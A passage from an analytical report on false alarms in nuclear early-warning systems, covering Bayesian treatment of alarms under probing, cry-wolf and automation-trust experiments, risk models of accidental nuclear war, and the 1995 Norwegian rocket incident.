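Staff who know that probing has increased false alarms will correctly give each alarm a 50% chance of being real. If one is a real attack, they may lose minutes waiting for more evidence or dismiss it. Staff who don't know about the probing will still put the chance at 91%, and may advise the president to launch when it is actually 50%.

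More evidence can restore confidence, and the rule is easier to apply to several pieces of evidence when written in odds:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before × P(alarm | attack) ÷ P(alarm | no attack)

The last fraction is 9,900 without the probes and 990 with them. If a radar with independent errors confirms the alarm and its fraction is 100, even odds of an attack become 100 to 1. But the confirmation helps only if the radar is much more likely to report missiles during an attack than during a probe. If the probe is a real missile, the radar's fraction falls close to 1 and the odds hardly change. American staff faced the same problem with the Soviet training launch of March 1980.

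Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how strongly to believe a warning, but not to decide when to act on it. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* uses Pearl Harbor to model an intelligence analyst's choice between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more. The analyst weighs the harm from a false alarm or a missed attack, the time a response would take, and what the leader seems to want. The signals may be independent or correlated, and two correlated signals give the analyst less information than two independent ones.

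### How crises changed the rule at NORAD

NORAD's old procedure included something like a prior. Blair, quoted in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely. Positive reports from any two of the three justified a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a false alarm from one type of sensor could be enough.

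Barrett and colleagues reasonably compare strategic intelligence to a Bayesian prior, but NORAD's version was crude. In a crisis, NORAD would have given a single satellite alarm the same weight after a month of probing as after a month of quiet, although the example above shows that it should count for much less after the probing. According to Blair, NORAD was also worried enough about sabotage to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack.

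### What a crew can learn from harmless alarms

A warning crew has to infer from experience how likely an alarm is to mean an attack, and all of its experience is of alarms without an attack. American officers held 147 conferences on possible threats in 1979 and the first half of 1980, all over harmless events. Suppose a crew initially considers every possible share of attacks among such events, from zero to one, equally likely. After *n* events, all harmless, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the next one is an attack at 1/(*n* + 2). After 147 events, this is 1/149, or about 0.7%.

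That is close to the 1% in the peacetime example, so a crew is sensible to doubt peacetime alarms this strongly. But the 147 events provide very little evidence about alarms in a crisis, when the example puts the chance of a true alarm at 91%. A crew that relied on its record then would dismiss a warning of attack that it should have believed.

A probing rival can also change the false alarm rate without notice. If it probes heavily for a year and then stops, the crew's record of false alarms will make later alarms seem less believable than they are.

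### Experiments on false alarms

Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" when people respond less to warnings after false alarms. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, credit it to Shlomo Breznitz, who published a book on it in 1984. They write that studies have repeatedly found that people respond less often after false alarms. But they also cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with a warning system than without one, even when its false-alarm rate exceeded 20%.

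Song and Wolfe note that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of road collision warnings precede a real near-collision. The low prior causes this, as it does for missile warnings in the peacetime row of the table.

Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, tested whether the timing of a false alarm matters. Eighty people drove for about half an hour in a simulator. Each driver received three spoken or written alerts to make way for an emergency vehicle. One alert was false, and no vehicle came. This was the first alert for half the drivers and the second for the other half. The researchers measured how long each driver held up the vehicle when it did come.

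At the first true alert, drivers who had already received a false one delayed the vehicle by 8.45 seconds on average, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true. The effect was fairly large. The interaction between the order of the alerts and the event had a partial eta squared of 0.20, meaning that it accounted for about a fifth of the variation left after setting aside the other effects. By the third alert, when every driver had experienced one true and one false alert, the difference had almost gone, with delays of 3.95 and 3.6 seconds.

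One true alert thus seems to have undone most of the effect of false ones. Nuclear warning crews never get a true alert, so every officer on duty is in the same position as the drivers whose first alert was false, and the next alarm will probably be false too.

Weibull and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people did not change how they drove when a few alarms were false, but did when most were. In another experiment, alarms of varying reliability interrupted participants as they worked on a difficult task. Most responded more often when more of the alarms were true, and their responses got worse as the workload grew. Some responded to every alarm and one responded to none. In a related study, about 10% of participants responded to all alarms or to none, which they said let them concentrate on their main task.

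Responding to alarms only as often as they prove true is a poor strategy for rare disasters. If 1% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 1% of all alarms, that person will miss 99% of the real events. Warning officers don't respond at random, but they could reach a similar result by giving each alarm only as much attention as past alarms seemed to deserve.

Earlier warnings can also speed up responses but reduce accuracy. Song and Wolfe showed 46 young drivers short films of real road hazards and played beeps at different times. Drivers located the hazard 77 milliseconds after it appeared when the beeps came half a second before it, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beeps and hazard came together. The earliest beeps reduced accuracy by about 3% compared with a session without beeps.

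### Trust that does not follow reliability

Other experiments vary an automated aid's reliability and measure trust directly. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), the aid became more reliable over time for some participants and less reliable for others, and everyone received immediate feedback on their own results. The aid's initial reliability affected how much participants trusted it, but trust then fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving.

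People performed better when the aid was more reliable, even though they did not come to trust it more. Reliability affected performance more strongly in the group whose aid was getting worse. The statistics for this difference convert to a partial eta squared of about 0.04, much smaller than the order effect among the drivers.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024) had predicted such a pattern from earlier results. People who first use a system when it is unreliable may never come to trust it much. If this holds for warning crews, better software will not quickly undo the distrust caused by years of false alarms. Petrov had good reason to doubt Oko in 1983, but an officer who doubted it just as much after the Soviet Union improved its satellite coverage would have trusted it too little.

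People's stated trust in a system also does not reliably predict how much they depend on it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes experiments with Caskade, an automated aid that recommended ways to avoid collisions. Participants who rated it as more trustworthy did depend on it more, but the relationship was weak. They also followed its advice less on difficult problems, where help might seem most valuable. The researchers suspected that its errors were more noticeable on those problems and that participants overrated their own judgement.

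Showing participants how confident Caskade was did not change how often they followed its advice, how safe the outcomes were, or how much they trusted it. The Pentagon now wants missile warning alerts to carry a confidence score, which is useful only if officers change their judgement when the score changes.

### Israel and the Egyptian exercises of 1973

The best-known military case of repeated alarms before a real attack is Israel's in 1973. That spring, Israel called up some of its reserves, at considerable cost, after seeing signs that Egypt was preparing to attack across the Suez Canal, but no attack came. In the autumn Egyptian troops gathered again, this time under cover of an exercise. Israeli military intelligence still rated war as unlikely on 5 October, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked.

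The case fits the cry-wolf effect, but repeated alarms were not the only cause. Israeli intelligence also firmly believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. In Bayesian terms, this belief kept the prior probability of war low, however many troops appeared at the canal. The spring alarm then strengthened the belief, because the head of military intelligence had played down the danger and turned out to be right. Because both causes made the warning less credible, the case cannot show how much damage the false alarms did by themselves.

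The Israeli case does show that trained professionals can misjudge a familiar signal even when they have a great deal to lose. But the Israeli analysts had days to interpret troop movements, while a missile-warning crew has minutes to judge sensor data. A satellite report of hundreds of launches is also harder to explain as harmless than troop movements that could be part of an exercise.

### How far the findings apply to nuclear duty crews

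A driver in a simulator acts alone, has no training with the alert and loses almost nothing by ignoring it. Warning officers work in teams, follow written procedures, report to several command posts and must send an assessment within minutes, whatever they privately expect. These arrangements could keep a crew responding as required long after its belief in the alarms has faded. SAC's crews ran to their aircraft on 6 June 1980, three days after an identical false alarm, because the procedure required it.

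Other differences make the problem worse for nuclear crews. Drivers learn within seconds whether an ambulance is behind them, and many of their alerts are true. A missile-warning officer may serve for years without a true alarm. Exercises with simulated attacks might give crews some of the benefit that drivers got from an early true alert, but crews who know they are in an exercise do not have to decide whether to believe the warning.

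Researchers would also find it very hard to measure how often a duty crew would miss an attack. They would need to show the crew a convincing simulated attack without saying it was a test, which would create the kind of false alarm the warning system is supposed to avoid. This happened by accident at NORAD in November 1979. The public evidence on crews therefore consists mainly of recollections and changes in procedure, and neither shows what an officer would have done in a real attack.

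The laboratory experiments don't show how large these effects would be in nuclear crews. The drivers were five times slower after a false alarm, but nothing suggests that a crew would be. The more general findings, that early experience counts heavily and that trust lags behind changes in reliability, are more likely to hold for crews because they appear in tasks with little in common. They are a reason for concern, but they don't measure how serious the problem is.

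### Estimating the risk of accidental war

Risk analysts have tried to work out how often false alarms might lead to a launch. They have no accidental nuclear war to study, so they break the accident into steps and estimate each one separately. Hellman writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that engineers already use this method for nuclear power and spaceflight, but that applying it to nuclear deterrence poses significant challenges. According to a RAND report, the United States does not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

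In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté‐Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four American policies that require different amounts of evidence before a launch: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. They used the reliability of the sensors, communication links and computers, and the steps needed to authorise a launch, to calculate two probabilities for each policy. The first was the probability of an accidental strike. The second was the probability that the United States could not respond to a real attack, because the command system had failed or the attack had destroyed part of its forces. They then examined the trade-off between the two risks as a state moves away from waiting for impact.

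This is the only model discussed here that focuses on both errors, so it is the most relevant to the question about probes. It is weaker on the second error. Paté‐Cornell and Neu call their analysis of how many forces would survive "very crude", yet the case for launching early depends on it. They model equipment failures and the destruction of forces, but not the possibility that an attack may go unanswered because staff refuse to believe a system that is working properly.

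In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis by an American naval officer, Marsh (1985) estimated how long it would take for a false alarm that could lead to war to occur, and her estimates differed enormously between launch policies. She counted six threat assessment conferences from 1978 to 1983, or one a year, and treated them as false alarms. She reasoned that if the United States were willing to launch on the evidence of one type of sensor, a dangerous false alarm would occur about once a year. A year was a lower bound on the waiting time, since the alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade the president.

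In Marsh's calculation, a mistaken launch under attack would require false alarms from two different types of sensor that overlapped by at least three minutes, the time needed to carry out a launch order. A land-based missile flies for about 30 minutes, so the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. With one false alarm a year arriving at random, the chance of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051. That is about once in 19,467 years, and it would be even rarer if the two alarms also had to match on where the missiles came from and where they would land.

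The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that sensors fail independently. Two sensors may rarely fail together by chance, but a single cause can trigger both. Marsh writes that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases, which does not fit March 1980, when sensors had detected real Soviet missiles. A rival that used missiles as probes could produce matching satellite and radar reports whenever it liked, and the figure of 19,467 years could not be used to estimate how often this happened.

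Marsh's method also, oddly, makes the coincidence even rarer for submarine missiles, at about once in 58,400 years, because she allows only nine minutes for the second alarm to match their shorter flight. But the short flight is what makes such an alarm dangerous, since by Marsh's own estimates a president who waited for two types of sensor to agree would have at most 2.5 minutes to respond to a submarine attack, and possibly none.

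In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the sequence from alarm to launch. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning. They believed both superpowers would feel forced to adopt this policy in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's data on false alarms, they estimated that a long crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm serious enough to set off a nuclear strike.

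A simplified calculation shows how the figure could be so high. NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983. At that rate, there would be about 21 during a 30-day crisis. If each had only about a one-in-thirty chance of outlasting the time available, there would be about an even chance that at least one would do so.

Marsh had criticised an earlier study by Sennott and Crissey for counting those conferences as false alarms, because NORAD settled most of them by ordinary procedure before any senior official had to decide anything. She also attributed their increase, from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, partly to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Her criticism weakens the 50% estimate, but it applies less in a crisis, when officers might be slower to call an ambiguous event harmless. A larger limitation is that the estimate applies only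 once a crisis has begun. It does not cover how often crises occur or whether a leader would launch.

### Adding crises and leaders to the calculation

Barrett and colleagues added both steps. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to an accident, and assumed that each type of false alarm arrives at random with a constant average rate (a Poisson process). If one type of false alarm occurs at a rate of *x* per year, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of the failures that would have to follow for a launch to happen, then that type leads to launches at a rate of *x* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … per year. Adding the rates for all types gives a total rate *r*, and the chance of at least one launch in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*).

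Many inputs are uncertain, so the authors ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing values from ranges. Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) describes several of the most important inputs.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |
| Conferences on possible threats per year | 43 to 255, from NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983 |
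| Threat assessment conferences per year | none or two |
| Average time to resolve a possible threat | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 |
| Chance that a leader launches on a serious false alarm in a crisis | 0 to 100%, all values equally likely |

The chance that staff have not resolved an alarm after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average time they need. With the most likely American values for launch on warning, staff have 20.25 minutes to resolve an alarm about an apparent land-based missile attack and would fail to do so in 0.3% of cases. For submarine missiles, they have 3.25 minutes and would fail in 40% of cases. This is why the model's risk estimate depends so strongly on where submarines patrol. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall by about two-thirds.

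In the main version of the model, the median chance of inadvertent nuclear war was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with the middle 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. In a second version, where leaders never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the median was 0.3% and the mean was 1%. Crises therefore account for roughly half of the mean risk in the main version, although the inputs imply an average of only a little over half a day of crisis per year. This makes a crisis day several hundred times more dangerous than an ordinary day in the model.

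The weakest input is the probability that a leader would decide to launch. No leader has ever launched on a false alarm, so there are no such launches from which to estimate it. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues treat every probability from zero to one as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. For calmer times, they use the one case they considered applicable, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. Updating on that case with the rule from the crew example gives an average of one third. Both averages depend far more on the starting assumption than on evidence about leaders, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably overestimates some of the probabilities.

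The model estimates the chance that an alarm reaches the president from the number of past alarms that did not, so each dismissed alarm lowers the estimate for the next one. If there have been *x* serious alarms a year for *T* years and none has reached the president, the expected number that do so is *x*/(*xT* + 2) a year. This never exceeds 1/*T*, however large *x* is, so this part of the estimate mostly reflects how long the system has operated without such an event. Adding a hundred harmless probes would barely raise it, and would make the staff look better at dismissing alarms. The model does not count the attacks that such staff might miss.

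The study's data are also old, with alarm counts that end in 1983, and the authors assume that Russian procedures and error rates resemble American ones. History is only a loose check, because 37 years without an accidental war are statistically compatible with any annual risk up to about 8%. Barrett and colleagues cite Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year for nuclear war between the two countries from all causes. The agreement between the two studies is weak support, partly because they share an estimate of how often crises occur and partly because Hellman's figure also covers deliberate war.

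### How often a probe would coincide with a crisis

All these calculations treat false alarms as accidents. Barrett and colleagues explicitly assume random timing, and warn that terrorists might choose to strike during a crisis. States also choose when to probe, so the false alarms they cause may not be randomly timed either.

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Again the numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a state probes its rival 24 times a year, that the two countries spend 14 days a year in crisis, and that the rival's staff fail to explain 1% of probes in time. If the timing of probes has nothing to do with crises, the expected number of dangerous events is

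24 × (14 ÷ 365) × 0.01 ≈ 0.009 a year

and the chance of at least one in ten years is about 9%. A dangerous event here means an unexplained probe during a crisis. It would lead to war only if several further safeguards failed.

| Changed assumption | Dangerous events per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009 | 9% |
| Probing stops during crises | 0 | 0% |
| Probing triples during crises | 0.028 | 24% |
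| Staff fail to explain 10% of probes in a crisis | 0.09 | 60% |
| Crises take up 0.57 days a year | 0.0004 | 0.4% |

The last row uses the average implied by the inputs of Barrett and colleagues, who in effect counted only emergencies like the Cuban missile crisis. An average of fourteen days a year would have to include many lesser confrontations, in which a misread probe would probably be less dangerous. The result differs about 25-fold between the two definitions.

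How governments use probes in a crisis matters even more. Probing is most dangerous then, but governments also have the most reason to check whether a rival is about to attack. Eisenhower suspended border flights for only six days during the Suez dispute, and Blair's observation that rivals step up reconnaissance early in a crisis suggests that such restraint is unusual.

The 1% is also unlikely to stay fixed. In a crisis, staff already consider an attack more likely and may demand less evidence before they raise the alarm, so a probe they would have explained easily in a quiet month could cause a serious alarm. Practice might lower the figure, since a crew that has seen twenty probes will probably recognise the next one sooner. But a crew quick to recognise probes may also mistake the start of an attack for one, and the calculation leaves that error out.

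If probes bunch together, as the American flights of the early 1980s did, the average number of dangerous events stays the same, but they are more likely to fall in the same crisis, so the chance of at least one in ten years is somewhat lower than 9%. A probe can also start a crisis, for example if the rival shoots down the aircraft. The next probe would then arrive when the rival was already on alert, so multiplying separate averages would understate the danger.

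## The Norwegian rocket launch of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway. A Russian warning radar detected it, and an alarm went up the chain of command. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Barrett and colleagues found this to be the one case they could use of a leader facing a serious false alarm in calm times. Nobody had meant the launch to provoke a response, but the radar crew had to judge a real object in flight, as they would if a rival used a missile as a probe.

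### The rocket and its flight

The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII. According to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*, scientists wanted to learn what drives a fountain of charged particles that rises thousands of miles into space from the daylight side of the Earth. To reach it, their instruments had to fly north over the Svalbard islands and climb to almost 1,500 kilometres.

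The scientists could not set the launch time in advance because they had to wait for the right conditions, which Deehr lists in *SCIFER-Ground-Based Observations*. These included green auroral arcs on a red background and pulsations in the magnetic field. The mission's lead scientist watched for them from an observatory on Svalbard. The rocket launched at 06:24:48 Greenwich time (09:24 in Moscow).

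| Minutes after launch | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Launch from Andøya | Project record |
| First few | The upper stages rise into the radar's view | Reconstruction from the flight path |
| Unknown | The radar raises an alarm, which reaches a command centre in Moscow | Probable, but no official record is public |
| Unknown | Yeltsin uses his briefcase | His own statement, which experts dispute |
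| 10 to 15 | The alarm ends | Later reports |
| 12 | The rocket reaches its highest point | Project plan |
| 19.75 | Ground stations lose its signal | Project record |
| About 24 | It comes down in the far north | Later accounts, consistent with a 12-minute climb |

The timing of the Russian response is much less certain than that of the rocket's flight. Forden and colleagues cite reports that Russian leaders tracked the rocket for roughly 10 minutes, until it was near its highest point, which fits the planned 12-minute climb. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Adjustments* says it took 15 minutes to establish that the rocket was harmless. A Russian newspaper reported that the crisis lasted half an hour, longer than the flight. Blair (1997) includes a minute-by-minute diagram but labels it fictional from the point where the Russian president orders a launch.

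### Why it looked like a submarine missile

The radar stood near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula in northwestern Russia. Forden and colleagues compared the rocket's flight with that of a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile, to work out what the radar could have detected. The Black Brant dropped its first two stages too low for the radar to detect. Its third stage also burned out below the radar's horizon but kept rising until it came into view. By then it was trailing the rest of the rocket at about the same speed and distance as a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage, still firing, resembled a Trident powered by its second stage. The rocket also shed its nosecone at about the same height and speed as a Trident would.

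The radar's resolution was too low to separate the two. Forden and colleagues consider it nearly certain that its computers were programmed to raise an alarm on such a pattern. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* states as fact that a computer compared the track with a stored database and identified a Trident. Russia has not released the official details, so this is a good inference but remains unconfirmed.

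According to Forden and colleagues, the rocket caused concern because its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. Although a single missile flying away from Russia seems an unlikely attack, a Trident on that path could have set off nuclear explosions high above the Arctic to blind Russian radars before the main attack arrived.

This explanation has some Russian support. Two Russian military newspapers described the same scenario in 2014, according to Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020). But their wording is almost identical, so they probably count as one source, which may go back to the American analysis. An officer at the warning station gave *Izvestia* a calmer account in 1997, saying that the rocket was heading toward Spitsbergen, the largest island of Svalbard, and that the situation called for no extraordinary action.

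### Norway's notice

On 21 December 1994, five weeks before the launch, Norway's foreign ministry sent a note to foreign embassies in Oslo announcing that scientists would launch three rockets between 15 January and 10 February, one of them a four-stage Black Brant XII. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005) has published the note in full. The scientists might launch on any day between five in the morning and noon, so the notice covered 27 mornings, or 189 hours, for a flight of about 24 minutes.

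The ministry wrote the note mainly for ships. It gave the areas where each stage would fall but not how high the rocket would climb, and it did not mention that this rocket was much larger than its predecessors. A careful reader could have worked out that the rocket was unusual from the fourth stage's predicted impact point, about 1,800 kilometres north of the launch site. The ministry asked the embassies to inform their governments but said no reply was necessary, so Norway did not learn whether the warning had reached any radar operators.

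To be useful, the note had to get from the Russian embassy through the ministries in Moscow to the early-warning army and then to the crew at Olenegorsk. Podvig suggested in 2005 that it might have been lost on the way, or that officials might have registered it without noticing the size of the rocket, since Andøya had already launched more than 600 smaller ones. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Podvig considers it most likely that the radar operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, never received the note.

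The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) goes further and says the message never reached Russian officials. That is doubtful, because the Oslo Nuclear Project, which has worked with Norwegian archives, says Norway had notified the Russian authorities. Norwegian files are good evidence of what Oslo sent, but they are unlikely to show which office in Moscow failed to pass it on.

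Even if the crew had received the note, they would have had to decide whether this track was the announced rocket. The note would have made that explanation much more likely, but it could not have ruled out an attack during the same 27 mornings. The crew would have learned more from a telephone call at the moment of launch. Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident.

### What Russia could and could not see

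Russia still had a full set of nine Oko satellites in January 1995, along with several warning satellites in geostationary orbit. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Russia had replaced failing satellites often enough to watch the American land-based missile fields continuously. The satellites would have detected a launch there well before the radars could.

Russia had neither a radar nor a satellite that could warn of Trident missiles coming from the Pacific, so an attack from there could have destroyed Moscow without warning. Tridents launched from the Atlantic could have reached Moscow less than 10 minutes after a radar first detected them.

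The satellites detected no launches from the missile fields, which was valuable evidence because a shot to blind the radars makes sense only if a larger attack follows. But Russia had no comparable check on the submarines, so it relied heavily on radar to judge whether a submarine attack was under way. Forden and colleagues suggest that this gap may explain why Russian leaders tracked the rocket for so long before ending the alert.

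Suppose, with invented numbers, that a satellite in position detects 95% of launches from the missile fields and never gives a false alarm. If it reports no launch, then by Bayes' rule the odds that those missiles are on their way fall to a twentieth of their previous value. If it is out of position, the lack of a report leaves the odds unchanged, and the crew has to rely more heavily on a radar that is no more accurate than before. The lack of a report is also weaker evidence against an attack in the first minutes, because a blinding shot would come before the main launch.

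This coverage did not last. By 2000 Russia had also lost an important radar in Latvia, and the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Oko satellites could work for at most 17 hours a day. If the same rocket had been launched then, it might have appeared when Russia could not check the missile fields from space.

Experts drew opposite lessons from this decline. *It's broken, so don't fix it* (Arms Control Wonk, 2005) noted that supporters of a better Russian warning system used the 1995 alarm as an argument for it. Podvig argued in a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005) that repairs would make an accidental launch more likely, a view he summed up as "no system, no problem". His advice is safe only if Russian leaders without warning data would wait for explosions before launching, since a false alarm could not then lead them to launch. If they would act on poor data,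 a second sensor that can contradict the first makes them safer.

### Who received the alarm

Podvig thinks word of the launch reached some command centre in Moscow. That day the news agency Interfax, citing a Defence Ministry source, reported that Russian radars had detected a missile and that missile defences had shot it down. The report shocked officials in Oslo. Russia had no missile defences in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story after about an hour.

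Yeltsin is the main source for what happened higher up the chain of command. He told the press that he had immediately contacted the defence minister and the generals he needed, and that together they had tracked the rocket "from beginning to end". This cannot be literally true, because the radar could not detect the first part of the flight. Nobody has published a record of the call.

Several vivid details each come from a single witness in *War Scare*, a 1999 book by the former CIA official Peter Pry. General Anatoly Sokolov, of the early-warning forces, recalled that a duty officer reported a ballistic missile launched from Norwegian territory. Sokolov said that on the best trajectory it could have flown 3,500 kilometres, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. The distance is less than 2,000 kilometres, so either he misremembered or someone misquoted him.

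Nikolay Devyanin, an expert on the warning system, told Pry that the crew did not want to be blamed for a repeat of 1987, when the German teenager Mathias Rust flew a light aircraft past Soviet air defences to Red Square. They followed their instructions and reported the rocket. Devyanin's explanation is plausible, since Soviet officers had been punished before for letting intruders through, but he was describing other people's motives.

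Some widely repeated details of the incident are not attributed to a named witness. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) says a commander reportedly mistook the falling stages for extra warheads. It also says the Russian press did not report the incident for a week, but Interfax reported it the same day and *Kommersant* discussed it on 27 January.

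Accounts of what the nuclear forces did are even harder to reconcile. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* says submarine commanders received orders to prepare for a nuclear response. Nikolai Sokov, who worked at the Russian foreign ministry until 1992, wrote in 1997 that the alert reportedly did not reach the launch crews at missile bases. Former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert" but not a full strategic one. Woolsey and Sokov can both be right if the alarm stayed in the command posts.

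### How dangerous the alarm was

Pry called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". He argued that no leader had ever before opened a nuclear briefcase because of a perceived threat, when he could have ordered an immediate launch. Joseph Cirincione, a writer on nuclear policy, went further in 2013, writing that Yeltsin's senior officers were believed to have told him that he had to launch. No named witness in the accounts that Russia Matters collected supports this claim, and several contradict it.

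Podvig gave the incident three out of ten for seriousness. He thinks the alarm probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army but is very unlikely to have reached Yeltsin. He says the Russian system was not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Defence Ministry research institute, told *The Washington Post* in 1998 that he had seen no danger, "none at all".

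Podvig was once less doubtful about Yeltsin's part. In 2005 he wrote in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. He now finds it plausible that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. None of the knowledgeable and disinterested people he cites confirmed that anyone had activated it on 25 January. But he cites only a private message that Blair sent him in 2014 as evidence of the demonstration. Both that message and Yeltsin's statement, which supports a real activation, are thin evidence.

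Yeltsin had a reason to exaggerate. Russia's war in Chechnya was going badly, and *Kommersant* suggested at the time that the rocket had given him a convenient way to remind the West of Russia's nuclear weapons. The warning forces had a motive too. *Izvestia* reported that they were resisting a plan to put them under the command of the missile forces, and an alarm that reached the president showed how important they were.

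Americans also found the story useful. In March 1998 a US senator recommended the *Post*'s report on the incident to colleagues who were about to debate NATO expansion (Congressional Record, 1998). These motives are a reason to discount the most dramatic versions, but they do not show that the alarm was trivial. Russian officers also had good reason to play down anything that made their system look incompetent.

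Earlier Soviet false alarms make the 1995 one look less exceptional. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces, but only one of them obeyed it.

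Podvig counts this widespread distrust of equipment among the reasons Soviet false alarms did not become more serious. It helped when the order was false, but the same command centres might have ignored a real one. In 1995 the crew at Olenegorsk reported what it saw instead of dismissing it, and left the judgment to others.

The evidence favours a less alarming view than Pry's. Most witnesses who describe the end of the alarm say officers recognised within minutes that the rocket was no threat. Blair, who worried more than most about Russian command failures, wrote that they had found it was heading far out to sea. No account describes anyone issuing the preliminary command, the step before a launch order. However, Podvig's confidence rests partly on a procedure inherited from the Soviet Union, which was to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating. Since 2020 Russian doctrine has expressly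 reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on reliable data that missiles are on their way, though Podvig thinks the practice may not have changed.

### The nuclear briefcase

Podvig describes the briefcase, known as the Cheget, as a terminal on a secure communications network that links the president with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Others often describe it as holding a launch button or launch codes. After receiving and checking an alarm, the General Staff contacts all three officials. If they agree to act, they use their terminals to send the preliminary command. A launch order requires a further decision.

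On this description, opening the briefcase starts a consultation, which is how the procedure should work when officers cannot explain a track quickly. The Russian military insisted afterwards that its system had stopped the alarm at the right point. Forden similarly thought Yeltsin must have seen on his display that no massive attack was under way. Yet he wrote in the same article that Russia had been poised for a few moments to launch a full-scale attack, even though the display he describes would have given Yeltsin a strong reason not to.

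If Yeltsin did open his nuclear briefcase on 25 January, several levels of command had already failed to settle whether the alarm was real. An alarm about one research rocket would then have reached a higher level in Russia than the alarm of November 1979 did in the United States, when warning screens showed 1,400 missiles but officers did not bring in the president. The consultation with Yeltsin would have worked, but it would have been one of the last safeguards left, and a frightened or badly advised president might have sent the preliminary command.

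If officials staged the scene the next day, it is weak evidence about the danger and the procedure. Barrett and colleagues would also have to drop their only case of a leader facing a serious false alarm.

### How a covert probe would differ

The rocket's course probably did most to end the alarm. Once officers saw that it was flying toward the Pole, they no longer had to worry that it would hit Russia, although they could still suspect an attempt to blind their radars. A state probing with a missile could choose an equally harmless course, but it would then learn less about how its rival responds to a missile that seems to be approaching.

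It also helped that there was only one rocket. Russian procedure distinguished between a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch, and a single target was the least likely to lead to retaliation. A covert probe with one missile would have the same safeguard, but a state that fired several to see whether the rival's response changed would lose it.

Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crew. Being open about the launch helped more afterwards, when Norway could produce a dated letter describing the rocket and where it would fall, and scientists could show what the instruments had measured. A state that had secretly probed Russia would have had to lie or admit it, and either would have been less reassuring.

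Radar could not show that the rocket was scientific, but its launch site could have helped, because Andøya had been launching research rockets since 1962. If Sokolov is right that the duty officer placed the launch in Norway, the crew had at least one clue that it was not a submarine missile. A launch meant to probe the warning system would offer no such clue if it came from a submarine at sea. If it came from a known research site, it might be mistaken for a scientific launch, and it would make later research launches from there harder to trust.

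Relations between Russia and the United States were fairly calm. Waller (1997) records in *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative* that, on the evening before the launch, President Clinton told Congress that no Russian missiles were aimed at American children. Two days before that, the head of Russia's missile forces had said on American television that his crews could retarget most of their missiles within minutes. Clinton's claim was therefore a better description of the political mood than of the missiles. Still, that mood made a surprise attack hard to believe, a safeguard that would be missing if a covert probe took place during a crisis.

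Even in that calm, Yeltsin suspected that the launch was a probe. The BBC's *Somebody perhaps decided to test us* (2026) takes its title from his comment on it. Soviet officials had suspected the same of the Korean airliner in 1983. A government that expects its rival to probe may mistake an accident or a scientific experiment for a deliberate test, and past probes give it reason to suspect one.

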